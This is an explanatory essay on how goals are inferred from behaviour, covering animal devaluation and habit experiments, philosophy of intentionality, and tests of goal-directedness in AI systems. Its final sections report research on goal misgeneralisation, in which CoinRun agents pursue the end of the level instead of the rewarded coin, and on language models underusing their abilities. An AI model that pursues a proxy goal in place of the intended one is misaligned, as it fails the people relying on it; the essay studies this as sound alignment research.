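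So a rat can appear to want the sugar or not to want it, depending on which action the experimenter counts. Balleine and colleagues suggest that learned reactions to food signals affect the action closest to the food, while the earlier action depends on how much the rat has learned it likes the reward. If they are right, the earlier action is better evidence of a goal, but only after the rat has had a chance to discover that its tastes have changed.

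### When a lever press becomes a habit

In experiments published in 1982, Adams varied how much rats were trained to press a lever for pellets before they learned to dislike the pellets. In the test, rats that had earned about 100 pellets pressed less than rats that still liked them, but rats that had earned about 500 pressed as much as those that still liked them. Both groups pressed the same lever in the same box, but the extra training had made pressing a habit, a learned response that a stimulus triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

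Habits complicate the distinction between purposive and structural behaviour. An overtrained rat's lever press is not structural, because it results from the rat's own history and an untrained rat of the same breed would not press. By the devaluation test, it is not purposive either. It is in the same category as a tic or a limp, except that it began as a way of getting food.

Dickinson argued in 1985 that lever pressing becomes a habit when the animal no longer experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets, rather than through repetition itself. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate, so it rarely finds out what would happen if it pressed less.

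This explains why the rule for giving rewards makes a difference. Suppose that, on average, one press in ten earns a pellet. A rat that presses 20 times a minute gets about 2 pellets a minute, and if it presses 40 times it gets 4. Now suppose that a pellet becomes available every 30 seconds on average, and that the next press collects it. If the rat presses at random moments *B* times a minute, it waits about 60/*B* seconds to collect each pellet, so the number it earns per minute is roughly:

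60 / (30 + 60/*B*)

A rat that presses 20 times a minute earns about 1.8 pellets a minute, and doubling its rate to 40 raises that only to about 1.9. Dickinson and his colleagues found that rats trained with this second kind of rule formed habits more readily, even with fairly little training.

His account also helps explain why long training does not always produce habits. In *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (1985), Rescorla and Colwill reported that it did not do so in their rats. An animal that learns two actions for two rewards keeps switching between them, so it keeps experiencing what each one does. In 2011, Klossek and colleagues found that choice during training had a similar effect in young children. The children performed two actions to watch different video clips, and then saw one clip until they were bored with it.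 Those who had been able to choose between the actions during training then avoided the one that led to the boring clip. Those who had practised the actions one at a time kept doing both equally, although the two groups had performed each action equally often during training.

### Beliefs and desires

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used these experiments to say when an animal's action is intentional. They set two conditions:

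- **The belief criterion:** the animal acts because it believes that the action causes the outcome.
- **The desire criterion:** the animal acts because it wants the outcome.

Devaluation tests for the desire. To test for the belief, an experimenter changes the connection between the action and the outcome while keeping the outcome equally attractive. For example, a rat can be given free pellets whether or not it presses a lever. As the review *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains, rats then press less, which suggests that they keep track of whether pressing makes a difference. In a stricter version, food comes automatically unless the animal acts, so the animal can get it only by not acting.

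A moderately trained rat meets both the desire and belief criteria, but an overtrained rat fails the desire criterion. Hershberger's chicks fail the belief criterion because they kept walking towards the food cup even when this drove it away. A normal runway would not have revealed this failure, because a chick that understands what walking does and one that simply walks towards food would both reach the cup.

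The main objection is that an animal can fail these tests and still act on a belief and a desire. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff criticised the criteria along these lines in 1995. People sometimes keep pushing a door that opens only when pulled. They want to get through and believe that pushing will open it, and they are slow to change their minds. A chick may likewise believe that it can reach something by walking towards it, and a hundred strange trials may not be enough to change that belief.

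The objection shows that failing the tests doesn't prove that a goal is absent. But if we could always explain a failure by a stubborn belief, no experiment could count against an animal's having a goal, and we could say the same of a moth that keeps flying into a lamp. A failure should count for more when we know that the animal could have passed. The evidence that the overtrained rat lacks a goal is therefore stronger than the evidence that the chick lacks one, since similar rats with less training did stop pressing.

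A rat might also pass these tests without any belief about what pressing the lever does. The sight of the lever might remind it of the pellets, and the memory of being sick might then put it off doing anything at all. Rescorla's experiments make this unlikely. His rats could press a lever or pull a chain, and each action had earned a different reward. After one reward had become unpleasant, the rats cut back mainly on the action that used to produce it, whereas a general reluctance to act would have affected both.

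This still leaves room for disagreement about the word "belief". A rat that meets Heyes and Dickinson's criteria must store information about which action leads to which reward and how good each reward is, but a short computer program could store the same information in two tables. The criteria specify what that information has to do, but not what else, if anything, a belief requires.

### The difficulty of creating habits in people

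In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that long practice turns people's actions into habits, as it seems to in rats. Their volunteers pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they no longer wanted it. Those who had practised for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had practised for three days carried on pressing.

Other researchers have had great difficulty repeating this. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe five failed attempts to create habits by longer training. In the first, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each wrist's signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that wrist was safe. On average, responses to its signal fell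 by 74 percentage points, while responses to the other signal fell by 2. The students who had practised longer were not significantly worse at stopping.

The second attempt used unpleasant noises and gave 72 people 4, 48 or 96 practice trials with each signal. Those given 48 trials adjusted slightly less well than those given 4, but those given 96 did not, which is hard to explain if repetition builds habits. In the third, de Wit and colleagues used a faster task with points as rewards. People made no more slips with signals they had seen 160 times than with signals they had seen 32 times. The last two attempts repeated Tricomi's experiment and did not get her result.

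These experiments show that the contrast between briefly trained and overtrained rats is hard to reproduce in people in a laboratory. They don't show that people have no habits, because thirty-three practice trials are few compared with years of leaving the same station, and someone who has just watched an experimenter unplug an electrode has an obvious reminder that there is no need to press.

Two other teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also failed to find an effect of longer training with Tricomi's task. But most of their volunteers kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten, even after only one day of practice. The teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that more training has no further effect.

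Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these volunteers still wanted the snack. A person who has had enough crisps may be happy to earn more to eat tomorrow. The researchers therefore trained 107 students to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which were worth money, and then announced that one of the two would now cost them money. Longer training again made no difference, but this time most students stopped pressing for the picture that had lost its value. Those who continued were more likely to have misunderstood the announcement. When the researchers reanalysed Pool's and Gera's data, they found that the less eating the snack had reduced people's desire for it, the less they had changed their behaviour.

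A claim that a person is acting from habit is doubtful if nobody has checked whether that person still wants the outcome. If the outcome is a snack, the group's average desire for it doesn't establish this, because a few people who now loathe the snack can lower the average while others would gladly eat more. The same problem arose with Balleine and Dickinson's rats, which pressed a lever for sugar before they had found out that they disliked it.

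Changing the test has not solved the problem. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a version in which responding prevents the reward, and it did not reveal habits either. Training outside the laboratory has been more successful. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, people trained with a phone game in their daily lives, and those who trained longer became less sensitive to a loss of value. But the most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had practised more and earned more rewards.

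Time pressure can also bring out habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues report that people who had to respond very quickly gave their old, practised responses, but the same people gave the right ones when they had longer to prepare. They still had the habit in the slower trials, but overrode it. The man at the station may be like them. If he turns left when he is hurrying for a bus and right when he has time to think, he has both an old habit and a present goal, and which one an observer sees depends on how much time the man has.

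## Can behaviour alone prove that a goal is there?

All the tests for goals so far are based on what an individual does, or would do, when conditions change. Someone still has to interpret the results, and people readily see goals, even in pieces of cardboard.

### Triangles with motives

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. The shapes were cardboard cut-outs that the experimenters moved a little between exposures, so they did not move by themselves or want anything.

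The experimenters asked 34 women undergraduates to write down what happened. Thirty-three described living beings, mostly people, though two saw birds. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, who turns up with another man. The men fight, she goes indoors to get out of the way, and the first man follows her in. The remaining student used almost entirely geometric terms, though she called the large triangle "he" near the end.

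A second group of 36 students all treated the shapes as people because they had been told to, but their descriptions were surprisingly similar. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and half thought two men were fighting over a woman. One thought the large triangle was a mother who was angry with her children for coming home late.

A third group of 44 students watched the film backwards, with the same instructions. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. Where the large triangle had seemed to hit the small one, the small one now seemed to hit the large one. In the chase, the large triangle was now in front of the other two shapes instead of behind them. Some students thought the two shapes were chasing it, while others thought it was leading them, in one case to a house it wanted to rent to them. Heider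 and Simmel concluded that viewers decide which shape is responsible for a movement partly from which one moves first and partly from the rest of the story.

The impression that something has a motive is therefore weak evidence that it has one, even when nearly everyone shares the impression. The 35 students agreed about the large triangle's temper, although the triangle was a piece of cardboard. Morgan's canon is a rule against over-attribution, but someone who sees a bully as soon as the film starts may not realise that they are interpreting what they see, and so may not think to apply the rule.

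### Infants and the efficient route

The tendency appears early. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), tested whether infants expect a moving shape to take an efficient route to its goal. They showed infants the same animation until they began to lose interest, then changed it and measured how long the infants looked. In such experiments, researchers treat longer looking as a sign that an infant didn't expect what it saw.

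In the animation, a small circle reached a large one by jumping over a rectangle. The researchers then removed the rectangle and showed two new versions. In one, the small circle made the same jump, although nothing was in its way. In the other, it went straight to the large circle. Infants looked longer at the familiar jump. If they had learned only what the movement looked like, they should have found the straight path more surprising, because they had never seen it.

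To check whether jumps are simply more interesting to watch, the researchers showed other infants an animation in which the rectangle stood behind the small circle, so the circle jumped over nothing from the start. These infants then saw the same two test versions but did not show the same difference in looking time. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) combines these results with those of a 1999 study and reports the same pattern at nine months.

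He also describes an experiment in which twelve-month-olds had to work out a goal that they never saw achieved. A large ball followed a small one. The small ball slipped through a narrow gap between two barriers, and the large ball went round them. When the researchers widened the gap, the infants looked longer if the large ball still took the detour than if it went through.

The title of the 1995 paper suggests that infants attribute beliefs and desires. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, argue for a weaker conclusion. Someone who explains that a chicken crossed the road "to get to the other side" has mentioned an outcome, but not a desire. An infant could likewise connect the circle's jump with the obstacle and the end point without thinking about what the circle wants. Csibra and Gergely admit that their experiments can't rule out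 that infants do attribute beliefs and desires.

Either way, the infants did more than guess at a motive. Like Singer, they had an expectation about what would happen when conditions changed, and the next animation could prove them wrong. But the circle had no goal, so even this testable kind of attribution can be wrong. A stream flowing round a rock would meet the same expectation, since it takes a straighter course once the rock is gone.

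### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that treating something as an agent is justified when doing so lets us predict its behaviour. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares three ways of predicting what a system will do.

From the physical stance, we use a system's physical make-up and the laws of nature to predict its behaviour, as a cook does with a pan left on the heat. From the design stance, we assume that the system will do what it is designed to do. We can then predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, but if someone fills it with liquid helium, we need the physical stance again.

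When we take the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We first work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has been able to find out, and then what it ought to want, starting with things like survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain. Finally, we predict that it will do whatever would best get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. If the woman has run out of milk and can see that the corner shop is shut, we predict that she will try the next one.

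"Ought to want" is only a starting point, because people also want things that are bad for them or peculiar to them. Dennett accepts this but says such desires need a special explanation. We would not guess that the woman goes out in order to miss her brother's call unless we knew something about her brother.

Dennett attributes beliefs and desires very widely. He says that a clam keeps its shell closed until it is convinced that the danger has passed, and that a chess computer leaves a knight alone because it doesn't want to lose its rook. He even mentions an electrician who protected a water pump by thinking about how lightning "wants" to reach the ground. But he requires an attribution to give us predictions that we could not have made as easily without it. Saying that a lectern stays where it is because it wants to be at the centre of the world does not meet this requirement, because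 we already knew that it would stay there.

For Dennett, any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way really has beliefs and desires; they are not just useful fictions. To explain why, he imagines Martians who can predict everything on Earth from physics. A woman's husband telephones to say that he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. An Earthling who overhears her can predict that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew nothing about beliefs and desires could make the same prediction only by calculating the movements of an enormous number of particles, so the Earthling's success would look like a miracle to him. He would have missed something real, because the husband would still have arrived with wine if the first shop had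 been shut or one road closed.

Dennett developed this idea in *Real Patterns* (1991). Roughly, a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of the data, even if the description leaves some errors to correct. Suppose the woman goes out for milk on 100 evenings, each time to one of four shops. Recording each choice takes 2 bits, so a full list takes 200. Suppose also that we already know which shops were open, and that the rule "she goes to the nearest open shop" is right on 97 evenings. Each of the three exceptions takes 7 bits to identify the evening and 2 to name the correct shop, or 27 bits in total. If we can state the rule in fewer than 173 bits, the whole description is shorter than the list, and the pattern is real whether or not anyone has noticed it.

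Philosophers disagree about how real this makes her goal. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds Dennett's position unclear and proposes a stricter criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If a system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can compute the interpretation. This helps to exclude far-fetched goals, such as a plan that we could find in the movements of someone who picks shops at random only by using a complicated code.

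Behaviour can also follow a real pattern without having a goal. "It ends up at the bottom" describes a marble in a bowl much more briefly than a record of its positions does, but the marble has no goal. Compressing the data is therefore not enough to justify the intentional stance, which must also provide information that a simple physical or design description would not.

### Does a thermostat want the room to be warm?

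Dennett accepts that the intentional stance works on a thermostat: the thermostat turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room has reached the temperature it "wants". But we can make the same prediction more easily from the design stance, because we need to know only that the switch opens above one temperature and closes below another.

The intentional stance also leads to some wrong predictions about the thermostat. If someone opened a window in January, an agent that wanted a warm room would close it or complain. If the boiler broke down, the agent would look for a heater. The thermostat does none of these things. We could avoid the wrong predictions by assuming that it doesn't know about windows or heaters, but once we have removed every belief that leads to a wrong prediction, we are left with a description of the switch.

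The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who was broadly on Dennett's side, turned this objection into a rule. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) proposes a "unity condition", under which we may attribute beliefs and desires only if they unify behaviour that otherwise has nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. We can describe all of this behaviour with one stimulus and one movement, so there is no reason to mention food. But if an animal digs in one place, climbs in another and waits by a hole in a third, we need to mention food to unify its behaviour, because its situations and movements have little in common except that each situation offers a way to get food and each movement is likely to get it.

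Bennett allows for mistakes, so the animal may dig where there is nothing to eat, provided that the place is similar, as far as the animal can tell, to places where digging would turn up food. The same method can help to decide between goals. When a monkey gives an alarm call and its companions climb trees, it may want them to climb, or it may want them to know that there is a leopard nearby. If it also calls when they could use the information in some other way, the second explanation is better.

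The unity condition excludes the thermostat and explains why the intentional stance is more useful for the woman. Bennett admits that unity is a matter of degree, so there will be borderline animals and machines. Dennett also regarded the difference as one of degree. He pointed out that the thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment, so hardly anything about it concerns heat. If the system had more ways to detect cold and deal with it, it would be harder to connect to something else without a redesign, and so it would be more reasonable to say that it wanted warmth.

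### Block's stored conversations

Both Dennett and Bennett judge a system by its actual and possible behaviour. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues that such behaviour can never be enough to show that a system is intelligent. He describes a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour without thinking.

The programmers of Block's machine first list every conversation that two people could type in an hour. They keep only those in which one party makes sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person answers, it looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and it repeats this after each answer. It can respond sensibly to anything, but according to Block it has "the intelligence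 of a toaster", and any clever pun it makes was thought of by one of the programmers.

Block supports his verdict with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and holds his own against both. We think he's a genius until we discover that he is copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. His moves are sensible, but they are not evidence of his own intelligence.

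Block was writing about intelligence, but he extends his example to robots, so it is easy to apply to goals. An agent's senses can distinguish only so many stimuli in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a movement for every possible sequence of them. Suppose they store whatever a woman who wanted milk would do. The robot walks to the corner shop, goes on to the next one if the first is shut, and stays at home if it has learned that the milk is sour. It would pass Singer's test, and even outcome devaluation, yet it only ever looks up its next movement. The programmers need not want any milk either, since they only worked out what someone else would do, so the robot's milk-seeking behaviour apparently occurs without anyone wanting milk.

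The obvious reply is that no such table could exist. Block himself supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

By comparison, physicists usually estimate that the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block mentions a smaller version, in which the programmers store only one reply to each remark. But if 50 of the 100 sentences come from the other person, the programmers still have to cover (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, possibilities.

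Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. This is a good answer to anyone who claims, as Singer did, that having a mind consists in behaving in certain ways. If the behaviour could occur without a mind, then having a mind is not the same thing as behaving that way, even if no one could ever build the machine.

The example of a machine that looks up every response in a table is a poor answer to someone who claims only that behaviour is good evidence of a goal. If a system copes with thousands of situations that nobody prepared it for, it must be working out at least some of its responses, because there isn't room for a complete table. However, this argument depends on a fact about what could be happening inside the system. Block makes a similar point about a proposal based on the work of the AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, which would count sensible behaviour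 as intelligent only if the system avoids searching through a rapidly multiplying number of possibilities. He says that anyone who adds this condition has already conceded that inner processes matter. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disagrees and argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour is what matters, not its processes.

Small lookup tables are a more practical problem. Singer's friend received only a few dinner invitations, and a card with a few lines on it could have produced all his answers. Block's table would be too large to build, but a test can rule out a table for that reason only if it includes many situations that the system's makers could not have predicted.

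Ruling out tables leaves other strange processes possible. Block also imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in someone's body and uses the calculation to move a robot exactly as that person would. He thinks this computer is not intelligent either, but his verdict is much less convincing here, because something in the calculation corresponds to every step in the person's thinking, whereas the table contains only the results.

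### Must the goal be inside the agent?

Many philosophers conclude that an agent has a goal only if it represents the outcome and that representation causes it to act. Jerry Fodor, for example, held that beliefs and desires are relations to sentence-like representations in the mind. Block illustrates the appeal of inner causes by noting that the same movements could be throwing a ball or a dance to shake off ants, depending on the mental state that produced them.

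This requirement rightly excludes the robot that looks up its movements. Each entry in its table specifies what to do next, but nothing in the robot represents milk as the thing to get. If we could find such a representation in another robot and change it from milk to bread, that robot should go to the baker's instead. Researchers look for this kind of evidence when they probe the inner states of AI systems.

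The requirement works less well for goals that aren't written down or stored anywhere. Dennett describes a chess programmer who said that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The description helped predict the program's moves, but no part of the program explicitly represented that aim. The tendency resulted from many other instructions working together. Even if bringing out the queen was only the program's style, and its goal was to win, people also have aims that they have never put into words, and it isn't obvious that each has its own representation in the brain.

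Dennett suspects that language makes us expect desires to be more precise than they are. If a waiter asked a customer exactly how many baked beans she wanted, she would have to name a number, say 200, and might even want that number from then on. It wouldn't follow that a desire for 200 beans had been in her head when she sat down.

A represented goal can also cause a movement without making it purposive. Donald Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The thought that he could loosen his grip upsets him so much that his hand slips. His desire for the outcome caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. Defenders of the requirement usually add that the representation has to cause the act "in the right way", but they have not agreed on what that way is.

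### Must the behaviour have the right history?

Other philosophers look to the past. In his 1973 paper "Functions", Larry Wright proposed that the function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z and Z is a result of its being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. In 1984 Ruth Millikan published a more detailed theory, in which the "proper function" of a trait is, roughly, what earlier copies of it did that explains why copies exist now.

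Wright treated behaviour similarly. In his account, an animal does something for the sake of an outcome if the act tends to bring the outcome about and happens because of that tendency. The explanation may lie in evolution or learning. For example, a rat may press a lever because pressing has brought it pellets.

The historical view explains mistakes well. Bennett discusses an animal that snaps at flies but sometimes catches a piece of bark blown past by the wind. If the animal lived somewhere with many bits of bark and hardly any flies, snapping would usually get it bark, and an observer who looked only for a constant result would wrongly conclude that bark was the goal. On the historical view, snapping is for catching flies because eating flies kept the animal's ancestors alive.

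Bennett, however, thinks we can explain the mistake without any history, because the animal does what would get it food in similar surroundings. He also points out that people attributed beliefs and desires to one another for centuries before anyone had thought of natural selection. This shows that we can recognise a creature's goals without knowing its history. History could still be relevant to what goals are, since people also recognised water long before they knew what it was made of.

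Wright's definition has stranger consequences. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices gas leaking from a hose but passes out before he can repair it. The leak continues because it knocks him out, so by Wright's definition, the leak's function is to knock him out. Millikan's theory avoids this result because the leak is not a copy of earlier leaks.

A harder case for Millikan comes from Davidson, who in 1987 imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and destroying him. By coincidence, the lightning also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" walks to Davidson's house and greets Davidson's friends. If he finds no milk in the fridge, he goes to the shop, and if the shop is shut, he tries another. He has the same brain states Davidson would have had, so he would satisfy most versions of the requirement that a goal be represented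 inside the agent. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the historical view he isn't trying to get milk.

Davidson agreed that Swampman would have no thoughts, at least at first, and Millikan accepts a similar conclusion. Many other philosophers find this incredible. Millikan's defenders can reply that nothing like Swampman will ever exist, and that a theory of real animals doesn't have to cover him. This reply has the same limits as the one about the size of Block's table. It gives us a good reason to use an animal's history as evidence of its goals, but it does not show that having a goal consists in having a history.

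Habits are a more ordinary problem for the historical view. The overtrained rat fails the devaluation test, but on Wright's account it still presses its lever for the sake of food, because pressing used to bring it food.

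## How are goals tested for in trained AI systems?

CoinRun is a simple video game. A character starts at the far left of each level, gets past monsters and other obstacles, and collects a coin at the far right. Only the coin brings a reward, and hitting an obstacle ends the level. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether AI agents can handle levels they have never seen.

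Agents learn such games by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, and the training process makes those that lead to reward more likely. The result is a policy, the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into actions. Nobody writes a goal into the policy, so researchers have to test the agent to find out what it is pursuing, much as they would with an animal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses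 them for something other than what training rewarded.

### Why the training levels could not settle it

An agent trained on levels where the coin is always on the right might be seeking the coin or simply going right. Both hypotheses predict that it will run to the right in training. If they give that move the same probability, say 0.95, then training runs provide no evidence for one hypothesis over the other, however many we observe.

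Now suppose we start the agent in the middle of a level, with the coin on its left. In ten trials, it runs right nine times and left once. The probability of this result if it goes right, divided by the probability if it seeks the coin, is:

(0.95⁹ × 0.05) / (0.05⁹ × 0.95) = 19⁸ ≈ 17 billion

Even someone who initially thought the coin hypothesis a million times more likely should now favour "it goes right" by about 17,000 to one. This assumes that the trials are independent. If one fault in the display caused all nine runs to the right, they would be much weaker evidence.

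The 17 billion also applies only to these two hypotheses. An agent trying to reach the wall at the end of the level would have made the same runs. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent with the goal of being at the wall should have stopped there or come back. The trained agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far.

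The agent had two parts, a policy that chose actions and a "critic" that estimated how much reward each situation would lead to. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. Someone who examined only the critic would therefore have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall, and would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

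It is less clear that going right is a goal at all. *CoinRun* (2023) compares a trained agent with a baseline that picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The trained agent outperformed the baseline by only 3.63 per cent, perhaps just because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. A better test would be a level with a dead end on the right, which the agent could leave only by first going left. The dead end would resemble the jar that William James imagined turning over a frog.

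When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for the coin much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and then scattered the coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere. Training can thus teach an agent to prefer the coin to the end of the level only if the coin is sometimes placed elsewhere, and a test can show which of the two the agent has learned to pursue only if it also places the coin elsewhere.

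### An agent or a device?

Comparing possible goals takes for granted that the system has one. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, tested this assumption too, with a formal version of Dennett's contrast between the physical and intentional stances. They describe a "device" by listing which output follows each input, and an "agent" by the outcome it works towards. If both descriptions are equally likely to begin with, then after we have watched a system's path:

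P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

The demonstration uses a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as an agent, the triangle heads for one of the balloons, with some mistakes. Described as a device, it reacts only to its last move and to what is in the square in front of it. This still allows about 280 trillion devices, because there are 24 possible situations and four moves to choose from in each.

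The figures below are negative logarithms of the probability of each path, so the better description has the lower figure. A gap of 1 means one description is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
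| Heads for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 if its goal can change; 92.1 if not |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle that goes straight to the magenta balloon is about 940 times more probable as an agent than as a device. The triangle that changes direction looks like a device if we assume an agent has only one goal, but like an agent if we assume its goal can change. The conclusion therefore depends on which hypotheses the observer considers, as it did in the example of Singer offering his friend dinner.

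Orseau and colleagues do not require an agent to plan. They mention the part of the Go program AlphaGo that turns a board position directly into a move. Describing it as a device would mean listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method uses only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is perfect for stopping the water, so the method might class it as an agent. They propose instead that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock fails this test because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

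In their example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chooses, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70, and if it chooses left, 0.30. If the ice changes so that it sends the mouse the wrong way three times out of four, the two chances swap. A mouse that wants the cheese and has had time to learn about the ice should then start choosing left, even though the cheese is still usually on the right. Most of Hershberger's chicks failed a similar test, in which their food cup moved away from them.

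A thermostat also fails the test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most trained policies the same way. The CoinRun agent no longer learns, so it does not qualify as an agent by itself, but the training process does, because training in a different game would have produced a different policy.

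This fits Hans Jonas's view that a torpedo's purpose belongs to its builders, but it may be too strict for language models. People usually pass Kenton and colleagues' test because somebody can tell them what has changed. A user can also tell a language model, which may then act differently even though its training is over.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Kenton and colleagues' criterion sorts systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree, and called their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In slightly simplified notation:

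MEG(π, *U*) = max over *m* of E_π [ Σ ( ln *m*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and *U* is a candidate goal, written as a score for each outcome. The sum runs over the system's decisions. At each decision, the system observes *s* and chooses *d* from *n* options. E_π is the average over what the system actually does. Each *m* is a hypothetical policy that achieves a particular level of success at *U* and is otherwise as random as possible, with one *m* for every possible level. The formula measures how well the most predictive *m* predicts the system's behaviour, minus how well we could have predicted it by assuming that the system chooses at random.

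For example, suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best *m* does the same, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Choosing at random between the two directions gives ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. If it always went to the cheese, its MEG would be 0.69, the highest possible for a single two-way choice. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as much.

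A goal that is easy to reach gives a lower MEG score, because reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. MacDermott and colleagues calculated MEG for optimal policies in a small grid as they enlarged the target area. The policies stayed optimal, but their scores for reaching the target fell because more of the other policies would have reached it by accident.

MEG is useful only if it leaves out some outcomes. If a system's own actions can count as its goal, any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score, since we can always say that it wanted to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative. But a system's score may be misleadingly low if it pursues something that nobody thought of measuring.

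The measure also describes behaviour only under the conditions observed. In its training levels, the CoinRun agent would score highly for seeking the coin. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing systems under interventions might separate true goals from ones that just happen to fit the observed behaviour, but they left this for later work.

### Do language models use the abilities they have?

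A mouse with a poor sense of smell and a mouse that isn't hungry may reach the cheese equally rarely, and MEG would then give them the same score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it like this:

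GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a language model was given three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. The model could measure the blocks any number of times, but the measurements had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. A single measurement of a 10 cm block was therefore typically out by about 1 cm, and the average of four measurements by about 0.5 cm.

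The researchers first measured each model's ability by asking it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it estimated heights just as accurately in the main task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two random blocks make a 15 cm tower on average, that a model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and that it builds 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A less capable model whose abilities allowed only 17 cm would score 1 for building a tower of the same height.

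Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities; Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and got 11.32 cm for one of them, although no block was taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but built its towers without doing so.

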